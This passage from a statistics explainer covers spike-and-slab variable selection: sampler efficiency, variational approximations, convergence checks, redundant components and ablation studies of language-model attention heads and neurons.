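$$P(\gamma_j = 1 \mid \beta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\omega}{\omega}\,\frac{p_{\text{spike}}(\beta_j)}{p_{\text{slab}}(\beta_j)}}.$$

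The sampler then draws $\omega$ and the noise variance as before. It does not compute marginal likelihoods, which saves time, but the chain can get stuck.

The component in the earlier example has an estimate of 0.2 from 200 runs, a slab standard deviation of 1 and even prior odds. If the spike has a standard deviation of 0.01, the spike and slab densities cross 0.03 from zero. While the component is excluded, its coefficient stays within about 0.01 of zero, and the indicator is likely to switch only if the coefficient lands beyond 0.03. While the component is included, its coefficient stays around 0.2, give or take 0.07, and the indicator is likely to switch back only if the coefficient falls within 0.03 of zero. Both events are rare, and they become rarer as the spike narrows.

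| Spike standard deviation | PIP | Average stay when excluded (sweeps) | Average stay when included (sweeps) | Inefficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.68 | 9 | 18 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.78 | 37 | 129 | 56 |
| 0.001 | 0.79 | 340 | 1,280 | 535 |
| Dirac, coefficients integrated out | 0.79 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 1 |

The inefficiency factor is the number of sweeps that carry as much information as one independent draw. With the narrowest spike, a chain of 5,000 sweeps carries as much information as about nine independent draws, and a chain of 300 sweeps might never switch. Narrowing the spike to imitate a Dirac spike therefore makes the sampler much less efficient while changing the PIP only slightly. It seems better to set the spike's width from the smallest effect that matters, and to use the other sampler for a true Dirac spike.

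### How many draws is a chain worth?

The inefficiency factor comes from the chain's autocorrelations. If $\rho(l)$ is the correlation between draws $l$ sweeps apart, then for a chain of $M$ sweeps

$$\tau = 1 + 2\sum_{l} \rho(l), \qquad \text{ESS} = \frac{M}{\tau}.$$

The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of independent draws that would estimate the PIP equally well. The estimate has a standard error of at most $\sqrt{\text{PIP}(1-\text{PIP})/\text{ESS}}$. For a PIP near 0.5, this bound is 0.05 with an ESS of 100, 0.025 with 400 and 0.005 with 10,000. With an ESS of 100, estimates of 0.45 and 0.55 are therefore hard to tell apart, even though they fall on different sides of the usual cutoff.

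Malsiner-Walli and Wagner compared two continuous-spike priors with three Dirac-spike priors on 100 simulated data sets, each with 40 observations and nine covariates. They discarded the first 1,000 sweeps and kept the next 5,000. The table shows averages over the weak and absent effects, which are the difficult cases.

| | Continuous spikes | Dirac, independent slab | Dirac, g-slab | Dirac, fractional slab |
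|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inefficiency factor, independent covariates | 24–26 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Inefficiency factor, correlated covariates | 27–30 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| ESS per second, independent covariates | 28–33 | 17 | 34 | 23 |
| ESS per second, correlated covariates | 19–25 | 15 | 43 | 27 |

The fractional slab uses a fraction of the data to set the prior. Per sweep, the Dirac spikes were about eight to twelve times as efficient as the continuous ones. Five thousand sweeps were equivalent to around 190 independent draws with a continuous normal spike and around 1,500 with a Dirac spike and independent slabs. The standard error for a PIP of 0.5 was therefore up to 0.036 with the continuous spike and up to 0.013 with the Dirac spike.

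Most of that advantage disappeared when measured per second of computing, because the marginal likelihoods take time to compute. The Dirac spike with independent slabs, which most of the examples here use, was the slowest in both settings. The g-slab was faster because one of the two terms in its marginal likelihood simplifies. Timings depend on the software, and nine covariates is a very small problem, but the ordering was much the same in the psychiatric patient data, which had 27 variables. For those data, Malsiner-Walli and Wagner ran the continuous-spike chains ten times as long to compensate. They also report that a spike with a thousandth of the slab's variance, instead of a ten-thousandth, gave similar PIPs with less autocorrelation.

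### Faster sweeps and guaranteed samplers

Even one sweep can be slow in a study with many thousands of neurons. With a continuous spike, the slowest step is drawing all the coefficients together, which takes time proportional to $N^2 d$ for $N$ runs and $d$ components. *Scalable Spike-and-Slab* (Biswas, Mackey and Meng, 2022) uses the fact that few indicators change from one sweep to the next, so the sampler can update the previous sweep's matrix instead of rebuilding it. On a maize data set with 2,266 observations and 98,385 genetic markers, this cut the time per sweep from 31.3 seconds to 0.65. Five thousand sweeps would take about 54 minutes instead of 43 hours.

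The new implementation runs the same chain as the old one. In a test on lung cancer data, with the same random numbers, the two produced identical indicators in every sweep. A chain that got stuck with the old software would therefore get stuck with the new one too, and it would run especially fast, since a sweep takes the least computation when no indicator changes. Biswas and colleagues leave open how many sweeps such chains need and how best to diagnose convergence.

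Mathematical guarantees exist only under restrictive conditions. *Spike-and-Slab Posterior Sampling in High Dimensions* (Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier guarantees required either effects that were very strong or very weak compared with the noise, or a number of observations that grew at least in proportion to the number of candidates. The first condition excludes the intermediate effects for which a PIP is most useful, and the second excludes studies with far fewer masks than components.

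Their own algorithm avoids a long chain. It first uses a method related to the lasso to find the components with obvious effects. It then proposes a small set of components that contains all the obvious ones, choosing the others as if the columns were uncorrelated, and accepts or rejects the set to correct for the correlations left out of the proposal. The algorithm works at any noise level and runs in polynomial time, so its running time does not double with each added component.

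Its guarantee holds only under several conditions. The design must be close to orthogonal for every small set of components. Random masks are well suited to this, because independent on-off switches, once centered and rescaled, are a standard example of such a design. The noise variance and the prior must be known, the slab must be normal, and the true effects must come from that prior. This last condition is much less plausible for a network, where few effects are exactly zero. If $k$ is the number of real effects expected under the prior, the number of runs must also be at least about $k^3$, multiplied by powers of $\log d$. That number is hard to estimate. For five expected heads $k^3$ is only 125, but the logarithms and an unspecified constant could make the requirement many times larger. For 50 heads, $k^3$ is already 125,000.

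### Variational approximations

Variational inference gains speed by replacing sampling with optimization. It searches a family of simple distributions for the member closest to the posterior. The usual family is factorised, meaning it treats the indicators as independent, which reduces a problem with $2^d$ models to finding $d$ probabilities. *Fast and Scalable Spike and Slab Variable Selection in High-Dimensional Gaussian Processes* (Dance and Paige, 2022) introduces a variational method for a flexible kind of nonlinear regression. The method performed about as well as MCMC and ran up to 1,000 times faster.

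A factorised distribution can't represent "one or the other". Li, Golub and Lu (2026), in *Adaptive mixture variational inference for spike-and-slab regression*, give the example of two substitute predictors. The posterior gives probability 0.5 to including only the first and 0.5 to including only the second, so both PIPs are 0.5. A factorised distribution with those PIPs gives probability 0.25 to including both and 0.25 to including neither, although the posterior rules out these two outcomes.

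The usual measure of closeness makes this worse, because it heavily penalizes an approximation for putting probability where the posterior has almost none. Suppose the posterior gives 0.49 to each predictor alone and 0.01 each to "both" and "neither". The factorised distribution with the correct PIPs of 0.5 and 0.5 has a divergence of 1.27 from this posterior. One with PIPs of 0.98 and 0.02 has a divergence of 0.67, so minimizing the divergence favors it over the correct PIPs. The result is that one predictor appears almost certain to matter and the other almost certain not to, and which is which can depend on where the optimizer starts.

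When the formula for one component is exact, the indicators are independent and the factorised family contains the true posterior. Ablation studies with many balanced masks come close to this case. But with 300 random masks and 1,024 heads, the most correlated pair of mask columns would have a correlation of nearly 0.3 by chance alone, and components that can compensate for each other in the network can create further dependence.

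Studies differ on how much correlation harms variational approximations. *Approximating posteriors with high-dimensional nuisance parameters via integrated rotated Gaussian approximation* (2019) compared three approximations on correlated predictors, and variational Bayes was always the fastest but had the largest errors in the PIPs. *Statistical Inference in Mean-Field Variational Bayes* (2019) found that factorised approximations understate uncertainty more as the correlation between coefficients rises. But *Variational Bayes for high-dimensional linear regression with sparse priors* (2019) reports that the factorised method still worked well in some correlated designs, and describes the effect of correlation as poorly understood.

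One remedy is to use a richer family of distributions. Li and colleagues average several factorised distributions, so that one can represent "the first predictor" and another "the second". On 250 simulated data sets with ten predictors, few enough to compute the PIPs exactly, this reduced the PIP errors every time. With 20 or 30 predictors the average error fell by 25 to 41 percent, but with 100 there was no clear improvement.

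Mai, Quiroz and Tran (2026), in *Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces*, keep the factorised family and change the objective. They draw $K$ models from the approximation and give each a weight $w_i$, its joint probability with the data divided by its probability under the approximation. In its simplest form, the new objective averages the weights before taking the logarithm:

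$$\text{standard: } \ \mathbb{E}\big[\log w\big], \qquad \text{importance-weighted: } \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\Big].$$

With $K = 1$ the two objectives are the same. With many draws, approximations score better on the second if their weights vary little. In the example with two substitutes, if the weights are scaled to average 1, their variance is about 600 for PIPs of 0.98 and 0.02, because the neglected predictor's model is almost never drawn but has a very large weight. For PIPs of 0.5 and 0.5 the variance is 0.92, so the correct answer now scores better. Mai and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the PIPs converge to their exact values as $K$ grows, even when the indicators depend on each other. Their worst-case rate is slow, since halving the error bound takes 16 times as many draws.

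Four versions of the method were tested on simulated data with 30, 1,000 or 5,000 correlated predictors, using 50 data sets of each size. At 30 and 1,000 predictors, all four estimated posterior inclusion probabilities (PIPs) with smaller errors than the standard objective, measured against long Gibbs chains. At 1,000 predictors, the standard objective often gave PIPs near 0 or 1 where the Gibbs chain gave intermediate values. The new versions also finished in 10 to 16 seconds, compared with 35 for the standard objective, excluding tuning time. At 5,000 predictors there was no reliable reference for the PIPs, but the new versions raised a score combining precision and recall by about 0.10 on average.

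The weights can also be used to check the approximation, since a few enormous ones mean that it has missed something. A common diagnostic summarizes how extreme the largest weights are. At 5,000 predictors, none of the standard fits passed it before further correction, compared with 50 to 68 percent of the new fits. On real data with 71 observations and 4,088 genes, no method had more than 8 of its 50 fits pass. An ablation study with 1,024 heads and 100 masks has a less extreme ratio of candidates to observations, but its variational PIPs would still need checking against a sampler.

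### Checks a user can run

A single chain can have good diagnostics and still give badly wrong estimates. *Modular Markov chain Monte Carlo with application to multimodal sampling* (2026) gives an example with 30 predictors in which the first two can substitute for each other. The posterior has two peaks, one where the first coefficient is about 25 and the second about zero, and one where these values are swapped. An ordinary chain that starts near one peak may never reach the other. Its draws can still show little autocorrelation and a large ESS, because the ESS measures only how well the chain has explored the region it visited.

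The simplest protection is to start several chains in different places, such as the empty model, a model with many components, and random sets of components. Biswas and colleagues averaged their PIPs over five independent chains, but comparing the chains before averaging is worthwhile. If two chains each have an ESS of 400, their estimates of a PIP near 0.5 should differ by no more than about 0.07 in 95 percent of cases. Among 1,000 such components, around 50 would exceed that by chance, so a few moderate gaps are harmless, but a gap of 0.3 is a sign of a problem. Agreement between chains is weaker evidence that the estimates are reliable than disagreement is that they aren't, because all the chains could miss the same peak.

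A researcher can check the software on a problem small enough to compute the PIPs exactly. Van den Bergh and colleagues used ten predictors of diabetes progression in 442 patients, which give 1,024 models, and both of their samplers reproduced the exact PIPs. Mai and colleagues did the same with 13 body measurements and 8,192 models. In an ablation study, a researcher could pick 15 components, some apparently important and some idle, and compute all 32,768 models with the same prior. A chain that succeeds on 15 components may still explore 1,024 components poorly. To test the larger case, the researcher can simulate outputs for a large balanced design with known noise and fixed $\omega$, where the formula for one component gives every PIP exactly. This test is also an easy one, because balanced columns do not produce competing peaks.

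To separate sampling error from sensitivity to the slab, the researcher can run several chains under each of several slabs. Here is an invented example with two components, four chains per slab and an ESS of about 400 per chain:

| | Chain 1 | Chain 2 | Chain 3 | Chain 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, $c = 1$ | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| D, $c = 100$ | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| E, $c = 1$ | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
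| E, $c = 100$ | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

For D, the chains agree under each slab, and their shared estimate changes when the slab does. The computation is fine, and running it longer would make the two estimates more precise without removing the difference between them. The researcher has to justify one slab or report the range. For E, the chains disagree under the same slab, so the computation has failed and the slab's effect is unknown. Averaging E's four chains gives about 0.5, but that mostly reflects how many started near each peak. Estimating E's probability requires a sampler that can move between the peaks, for instance by swapping one component for another in a single step.

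Even if the chains agree under every reasonable slab, the PIP could change with fresh ablations, and for a weak effect it can change a great deal. Using more masks can reduce this variation, but running more sweeps cannot.

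## What happens when components overlap or back each other up?

Components that can substitute for each other make sampling difficult, and they make posterior inclusion probabilities hard to interpret even when the software computes them exactly.

### One effect, several candidates

Suppose a researcher always switched components A and B on and off together, so that their columns are identical. The data then contain information only about their combined effect. Take 200 runs with $\sigma = 1$, $c = 1$, standardized columns and $\omega = 0.05$, and let the estimated combined effect be 0.28, about four standard errors from zero. A lone component with this estimate would have a PIP of 0.90. With two candidates, there are four possible models:

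| Model | Bayes factor against "neither" | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.05 |
| A only | 172 | 0.47 |
| B only | 172 | 0.47 |
| Both | 124 | 0.02 |

The probability that at least one of the two overlapping components matters is 0.95, but each has a posterior inclusion probability (PIP) of only 0.48. The median probability model drops both because its cutoff is a PIP of 0.5.

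For two exact copies,

$$\text{PIP} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{both}) - P(\text{neither})\big],$$

so both fall below the cutoff whenever "neither" is more probable than "both". This is usually a close call, and if the columns differ a little, the data often push one of the two above one half. With more copies, the failure is much clearer. In the same setting, three copies have PIPs of 0.33 each and five have PIPs of 0.21, while the probability that at least one matters rises to 0.97 and 0.98.

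Barbieri and Berger give an extreme example with three or more nearly identical covariates, all excellent predictors, where the only permitted models contain one covariate or none. With $k$ covariates, each has a PIP of about $1/k$, so the median probability model is empty and predicts very badly. They had not seen this happen in practice. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* checked the two-covariate case over correlations from −0.9 to 0.9. The median probability model was the best single model for prediction in 84 to 92 percent of cases, depending on how many covariates had real effects. When it was not the best, it almost always included too few variables.

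Giving each component even prior odds causes the opposite mistake. If ten copies each have $\omega = 1/2$, the prior probability that at least one matters is 0.999. If their estimated combined effect is exactly zero, the posterior probability is still 0.97, and each copy has a PIP of 0.46, almost the same as A and B have for a real effect. A PIP just below one half is therefore weak evidence of whether a component that has copies matters.

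A dilution prior fixes the group's prior probability and divides it among the copies, so each of $k$ copies gets a prior inclusion probability of $1-(1-\omega)^{1/k}$. For A and B, this lowers the prior from 0.05 to about 0.025. The probability that at least one matters returns to 0.90, as for a lone component. The individual PIPs fall further, to 0.45, so dilution makes sense only if the researcher stops applying the cutoff to single components.

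### Independent slabs and g-slabs

When columns are correlated, the choice between an independent slab and a g-slab strongly affects the PIPs. Malsiner-Walli and Wagner repeated their simulation of 40 observations and nine covariates with a correlation of 0.8 between neighboring covariates. They counted how often each weak or absent effect had a PIP above one half. Depending on the covariate, this happened in 44 to 60 of 100 data sets under the independent slab and in 2 to 10 under the g-slab.

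Much of the difference comes from the penalty for adding a second covariate when its neighbor is already in the model. For standardized columns with correlation $r$, the penalties are

$$\text{independent: } \log\!\Big(1 + Nc(1-r^2) + \frac{r^2}{1 + 1/(Nc)}\Big), \qquad \text{g-slab: } \log(1+g).$$

The independent slab allows the second covariate an effect of the usual size, but the first covariate can already produce most of that effect. Only the unshared part, a fraction $1-r^2$ of the column's variance, adds new predictions, so the penalty is small. The g-slab widens as the columns become more alike, which keeps its penalty constant. With $N = 40$, $c = 1$, $g = 40$ and $r = 0.8$, the penalty is $\log 16$ under the independent slab and $\log 41$ under the g-slab, and the Bayes factor is about 1.6 times as large under the independent slab.

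A factor of 1.6 is too small to explain such different counts. Most covariates in the simulation have a correlated neighbor on each side, which raises the factor to about 2. The analysis also estimated $\omega$ from the data, so each extra inclusion raised the prior odds of the others. With only 40 observations, the independent slab shrinks strong effects noticeably, and a correlated neighbor can account for the part of the effect that was shrunk away.

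Neither slab was better at telling weak effects from absent ones. The independent slab included 54 percent of the weak effects and 50 percent of the absent ones, while the g-slab included 9 and 4 percent. Both misclassified about 48 percent of these effects. Malsiner-Walli and Wagner recommend the g-slab for avoiding false positives and the independent slab for avoiding missed effects.

In their patient data, the g-slab lowered drug F's PIP from 0.81 to 0.49, a 4.4-fold drop in the odds. Correlation probably explains little of this, because only three pairs of variables had correlations above 0.4 and none included drug F. The columns' unequal variances are a more likely cause. For an uncorrelated column, the independent slab's penalty, $\log(1 + Ns^2c)$, shrinks as the variance $s^2$ shrinks, while the g-slab's penalty does not. If a tenth of the 231 patients took the drug, then $s^2 = 0.09$,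 and the penalty is $\log 22$ with the independent slab and $\log 232$ with the g-slab. That difference alone would lower the odds by a factor of about 3.3.

### Reporting groups instead of single components

The simplest remedy is to report a joint inclusion probability, the probability that at least one member of a group is in the model. A researcher who has run a sampler can estimate it from the share of draws that include any member. The individual PIPs are not enough to calculate it, because two PIPs of 0.5 are consistent with a joint probability of 1 if exactly one component matters, 0.75 if the indicators are independent, and 0.5 if the components matter only together. The sum of the PIPs is the expected number of real effects in the group. *Large-scale machine learning-based phenotyping significantly improves genomic discovery* (2020) used this sum to estimate how many genetic variants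 affect the shape of the optic nerve.

A group prior builds the grouping into the model. In *Annotation-Informed Block-Sparse Bayesian Modeling for cis-Expression Prediction*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026) predicted gene activity from nearby genetic variants, which are often strongly correlated. They divided the variants into blocks and gave each block its own inclusion indicator. If a block's indicator is 0, all its variants are excluded, and if it is 1, each variant has its own indicator as usual. With this prior and another that favored variants close to the gene, 3,518 genes passed their tests of predictive accuracy, compared with 3,130 without the two priors. Most of the improvement came from the blocks. This is evidence of better prediction, but the study didn't test whether the inclusion probabilities were accurate.

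Geneticists also use credible sets, which don't require the researcher to define groups in advance. In fine-mapping, they look for the variant in a stretch of DNA that affects a trait, even though neighboring variants are often inherited together. A 95 percent credible set is a set of variants with at least a 95 percent probability of containing one that has an effect. SuSiE, short for "Sum of Single Effects", is a popular method for finding these sets. According to *Bayesian variable selection in a Cox proportional hazards model* (2025), its designers built it specifically for very highly correlated variables.

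SuSiE writes the vector of coefficients as a sum of $L$ vectors, each with exactly one nonzero entry. For a single effect with equal priors and standardized columns, the probability that component $j$ is the one responsible is

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp\!\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\tfrac{x}{1+x} z_j^2\big)}{\sum_k \exp\!\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\tfrac{x}{1+x} z_k^2\big)}.$$

Suppose four components with similar columns have $z^2$ values of 18, 17, 14 and 6 when tested separately, again with 200 runs. Their probabilities are 0.57, 0.35, 0.08 and 0.001. SuSiE builds the credible set by adding components in decreasing order of probability until the total reaches 0.95. The first two reach only 0.92, so the set contains three. A cutoff of one half would keep only the first component, which has a 43 percent chance of being the wrong one.

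When there are several effects, SuSiE estimates each in turn from what the others leave unexplained, and repeats until the estimates converge. This variational approximation treats the $L$ effects as independent of each other, but not the inclusion indicators. A single effect can therefore represent "A or B, but not both", which the usual factorised approximation can't.

The probabilities for each effect add up to 1 even if there is no effect to find, in which case they spread over many unrelated components and the credible set is huge. *Controlled Discovery and Localization of Signals via Bayesian Linear Programming* (2022) notes that SuSiE handles this with a heuristic check, reporting a set only if every pair of its members has a correlation above 0.5. The choice of $L$ can also matter. *Proteogenomic links to human metabolic diseases* found that SuSiE sometimes returned overlapping or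 highly correlated sets, and avoiding them required trying values of $L$ from 2 to 10.

### Correlated latents and random masks

The closest match to fine-mapping in a network is a regression of some behavior on recorded activations. Suppose a researcher records which SAE latents are active on each prompt and whether the model refuses to answer. Latents that fire on the same prompts have correlated columns, as neighboring genetic variants do, so the probability of a single effect is split among them and each gets a lower PIP. Reporting a credible set of three such latents would be more accurate than reporting only the one with the highest PIP.

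Ablations can separate such latents because the researcher can remove one and leave the other. If each component is switched on or off independently at random, columns correlate only by chance, typically at around 0.02 with 2,000 masks. SuSiE then adds little, because any set of two or more components would fail its correlation check.

Latents that rarely fire are an exception. Suppose two latents fire on the same 5 percent of inputs, and the regression uses their values after masking. Their columns still have a correlation of nearly 0.5, because both are zero on the other 95 percent. Restricting the regression to inputs on which the latents fire removes this correlation, and so does giving each input its own intercept.

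### When one component takes over from another

Random masks remove correlations between columns but not interactions inside the network. Suppose the output is 2 if head A or head B is on, and 0 if both are off. Ablating the heads one at a time gives each an effect of zero, although removing both lowers the output from 2 to 0. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate and report that standard methods for finding circuits often detect only part of it.

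In an ablation regression, the result depends on how many heads are off at once, because A matters only in the runs where B is off. If each head is off in a share $q$ of the runs, A's average effect is $2q$. The table assumes 2,000 runs, total noise with a standard deviation of 1, $c = 1$ without standardizing, $\omega = 0.05$, and an estimate equal to the average effect.

| Share of heads off | Average effect of A | Standard errors from zero | PIP |
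|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.12 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 9.7 | >0.99 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 22 | >0.99 |

The 5 and 10 percent rates that Shah and colleagues used for image classifiers would be too low to detect this pair. It can be detected at higher rates, but the network is then further from normal operation. Components with more backups require even higher rates. If any one of five heads is enough, the average effect of each is $2q^4$, which is only 0.125 with half of the heads off.

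Real models do compensate for ablations. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer often made up for it. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and might have explained the redundancy. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same for individual heads. It compared the change in the correct token's score after ablating a head with the head's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the score. If a head directly adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

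This self-repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next. A head with backups is therefore more likely to appear weak than idle, which puts it in the range where the PIP depends most on the slab's width. Rushing and Nanda also attribute perhaps 30 percent of the repair to normalization, which rescales the model's running vector before the final output. Ablating a head usually shortens that vector, so rescaling amplifies whatever remains. This part of the interaction does not come from any particular backup head.

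Even genuine compensation can work in different ways. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied a task in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right name, and ablated the heads that copy this name to the output. Some of the remaining heads then began copying the name, while others that normally suppress it suppressed it less.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, compared single and group ablations. They asked models to name the main object in a picture and blocked the flow of image information through chosen heads. When they blocked one head at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B, in 80 percent of cases no head accounted for more than 5 percent of the effect. They then blocked random groups of heads and fitted an ablation regression to the results. In each of the ten models they tested, the regression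 explained more than 77 percent of the variance on average. Disabling the behavior took many more heads than restoring it, and the gap grew with model size, which suggests that larger models have more redundancy.

Other components interact in the opposite way because the behavior depends on all of them. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examined induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. The researchers ablated five of these heads, then the rest of the group they belonged to, and then the whole group. In four models, the effects of the first two ablations added up to far more than the effect of the third. Ablating heads one at a time easily detects this kind of interaction but overstates the heads' total contribution.

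### Testing pairs

A regression can include interactions through a product term for each pair of components:

$$y \approx b + w_A m_A + w_B m_B + w_{AB}\, m_A m_B.$$

For the OR gate, the coefficients are $w_A = w_B = 2$ and $w_{AB} = -2$. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) measures $w_{AB}$ with the sign reversed: the damage from ablating both components minus the sum of the damages from ablating each alone. It found sizable interactions between heads and MLP blocks in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

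Product terms can also reveal components whose average effect is zero. Rushing and Nanda found that some ablations improved the model's predictions because the repair overshot. Suppose the output is 2 whenever A is on, but when A is off, it is 3 if B is on and 1 if B is off. A's average effect in balanced masks is zero, so more runs will not give its main term a high PIP, but the product of A and B has a coefficient of −2. To decide whether the model relies on A at all, a researcher would need the probability that at least one term containing A is included.

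The product $m_A m_B$ has a correlation of 0.58 with $m_A$ in balanced masks, which brings back the problem of overlapping columns. Subtracting one half from every switch before multiplying removes this correlation. Even then, the product column has a quarter of the variance of a single switch, so estimating its coefficient with the same precision takes four times as many runs. If each head were off in only 5 percent of runs, a given pair would be off together in about 5 runs out of 2,000.

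The greater difficulty is the number of pairs. The 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776 pairs, so least squares would need more than half a million runs. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 27,261 and 705,078 pairs of heads and MLP blocks, and between 26 and 61 billion pairs of neurons.

A spike-and-slab prior can handle more candidates than runs, but it has to correct for the number of candidates. If five heads and five pairs have real effects, the prior odds are about 1 to 204 for a head and 1 to 105,000 for a pair. With 2,000 balanced runs, $\sigma = 1$ and $c = 1$, a head's estimate must be 4.1 standard errors from zero to reach a PIP of one half, and a pair's must be 5.3. Pairs also have larger standard errors, so an interaction has to be about 2.6 times as large as a main effect to reach the same PIP. The OR gate's coefficient of −2 is easily large enough, but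 the interactions from many partial backups would be too small.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by searching for interactions instead of listing them all. It runs the model under random masks, fits decision trees to the outputs, and extracts the strongest interactions from the trees. An earlier method, SPEX, needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions among up to five of 100 input features, and ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many. It works because interactions in language models tend to be hierarchical. For example, when three features had a strong joint effect, most pairs of them usually did too. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accounting for interactions let Butler and colleagues remove more attention heads than they could with the lasso.

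Testing pairs only within a shortlist takes less compute, since thirty heads form just 435 pairs. But a shortlist based on single ablations would leave out the heads that have backups, so the researcher should choose it using runs with many heads ablated, or using direct effects. To check one negative finding, it may be enough to ablate the suspected backups and then see whether also ablating the head in question lowers performance further.

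## Can neurons, heads and learned features be ranked by inclusion probability?

An ablation regression tests a trained network by switching off its parts. Researchers have also assigned inclusion probabilities to neurons by training networks with a spike-and-slab prior on the weights. Their main aim was to make networks smaller.

### Training a network under the prior

Jantre, Bhattacharya and Maiti (2021), in *Layer Adaptive Node Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks*, gave each hidden neuron $j$ in layer $l$ an inclusion indicator $\gamma_{lj}$. The prior covers the whole vector $\mathbf{w}_{lj}$ of weights that feed into the neuron:

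$$P(\gamma_{lj}=1)=\omega_l, \qquad \mathbf{w}_{lj}=\mathbf{0}\ \text{ if } \gamma_{lj}=0, \qquad \mathbf{w}_{lj}\sim\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0},\,\sigma_0^2 I)\ \text{ if } \gamma_{lj}=1.$$

A neuron with an indicator of 0 no longer responds to its input. The data are training examples, such as labeled images, and the unknowns are the weights and the indicators. Jantre and colleagues fitted a factorized variational approximation, which gives every neuron its own inclusion probability. They set the slab variance $\sigma_0^2$ to 1 in all their experiments.

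The method removed many neurons with little loss of accuracy. On images of handwritten digits, it removed about 80 percent of the first layer and 90 percent of the second in a network with two hidden layers of 400 neurons. The reduced network's accuracy was about two points below that of a similar network with all its neurons. On simulated data with 20 neurons per layer, the method kept seven neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The typical prediction error was 1.19, compared with 1.16 for the full network and 1 for a perfect model.

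The prior inclusion probabilities come from a formula in the paper's theory and can be so small that Jantre and colleagues tuned a constant in it to keep them above $10^{-50}$. The slab's width may matter more than these probabilities. A first-layer neuron in the digit network has 784 incoming weights and a bias, and the penalty for a wide slab applies to each of them. Making the slab ten times as wide divides the posterior odds by ten for one well-measured coefficient, so it would divide them by $10^{785}$ for 785 such coefficients. The real change would be smaller, because a weight that the data barely constrain keeps a posterior close to the slab and adds little to the penalty.

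In a later paper, *Spike-and-slab shrinkage priors for structurally sparse Bayesian neural networks*, Jantre, Bhattacharya and Maiti (2023) compared the normal slab with the group lasso and the group horseshoe, whose widths vary from neuron to neuron. In a small image network trained on the digits, the normal slab kept 6.2 percent of the weights, the group lasso 4.3 percent and the group horseshoe 3.0 percent. The formula for $\omega_l$ changed along with the slab, so the slab alone may not explain the difference. The 6.2 percent figure also had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over three runs. In two larger networks, where $\omega_l$ was the same for every slab, all three kept similar shares of the weights, 76 to 80 percent in one network and 54 to 55 percent in the other.

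Jantre and colleagues report that the slab variance made little difference in the small networks, although they tuned it to 0.04 for the larger ones. Their comparisons cover accuracy, the number of surviving weights and the amount of computation. They don't show whether the same neurons survive under each slab, which a ranking also requires.

Symmetry is a more basic obstacle to ranking neurons this way. Swapping two neurons in the same hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. Since the prior treats all neurons in a layer alike, their exact posterior inclusion probabilities (PIPs) are equal. Jantre and colleagues generated data from a network with two hidden neurons and fitted a network with 20. If exactly two neurons are needed, each of the 20 has an exact PIP of 0.1, and the median probability model includes none of them.

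The fitted network nevertheless kept some neurons and removed others, because the variational approximation settled on one of many equivalent arrangements. Its inclusion probabilities may describe that arrangement well, but training from a different starting point could have given the same roles to other neurons. The paper's main theorem is about the network's predictions, not the inclusion probability of any particular neuron. Under certain conditions, as the training set grows, the approximation concentrates on networks that predict almost as well as the true function.

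Inclusion probabilities also describe only a network trained under the spike-and-slab prior. The weights of an existing language model are already known, so there is nothing to infer about whether they are zero. Finding out how the model's behavior depends on each neuron requires experiments on the trained model.

### Choosing how many neurons to keep

Ekwe, Shako and Fokoué (2026), in *Neural Feature Governance*, use the same prior and slab but replace the cutoff of one half with a rule called "neural atom prevalence". It ranks the neurons in each layer by inclusion probability and keeps as many as the layer most probably needs. Fokoué first proposed the rule in 2008 for linear regression, for cases where no candidate reaches an inclusion probability of one half.

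To find the most probable number, the method treats the indicators as independent and adds the neurons one at a time. If $p_j$ is the inclusion probability of neuron $j$, and $P_j(k)$ is the probability that exactly $k$ of the first $j$ neurons belong in the network, then

$$P_j(k) = (1-p_j)\,P_{j-1}(k) + p_j\,P_{j-1}(k-1).$$

For PIPs of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90, 0.79 and 0.55, the most probable number of included components is four, with a probability of 0.46, compared with 0.38 for five. The rule therefore drops the component with a PIP of 0.55, which a cutoff of one half would keep. The rule also avoids an empty selection when several components are copies of each other. For five copies with PIPs of 0.21, the most probable number is one, so the rule keeps one copy, though the choice of which is arbitrary. Avoiding empty selections can also be a weakness. If 100 neurons each have a PIP of 0.03,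 the rule keeps three of them, and each is almost certainly the wrong choice.

The full method first removes the smallest weights over several rounds of training, then trains the remaining network under the spike-and-slab prior, applies the rule, and finally resets the surviving neurons to their starting values and retrains them. On the digits, the first stage left 380 of the 400 neurons in one layer and all 400 in the other. Selecting by inclusion probability then reduced these to 20 and 43. The smaller network was about 97 percent accurate, compared with 99 percent for the full network. On the simulated data, by contrast, Ekwe and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to the first stage, which doesn't use inclusion probabilities.

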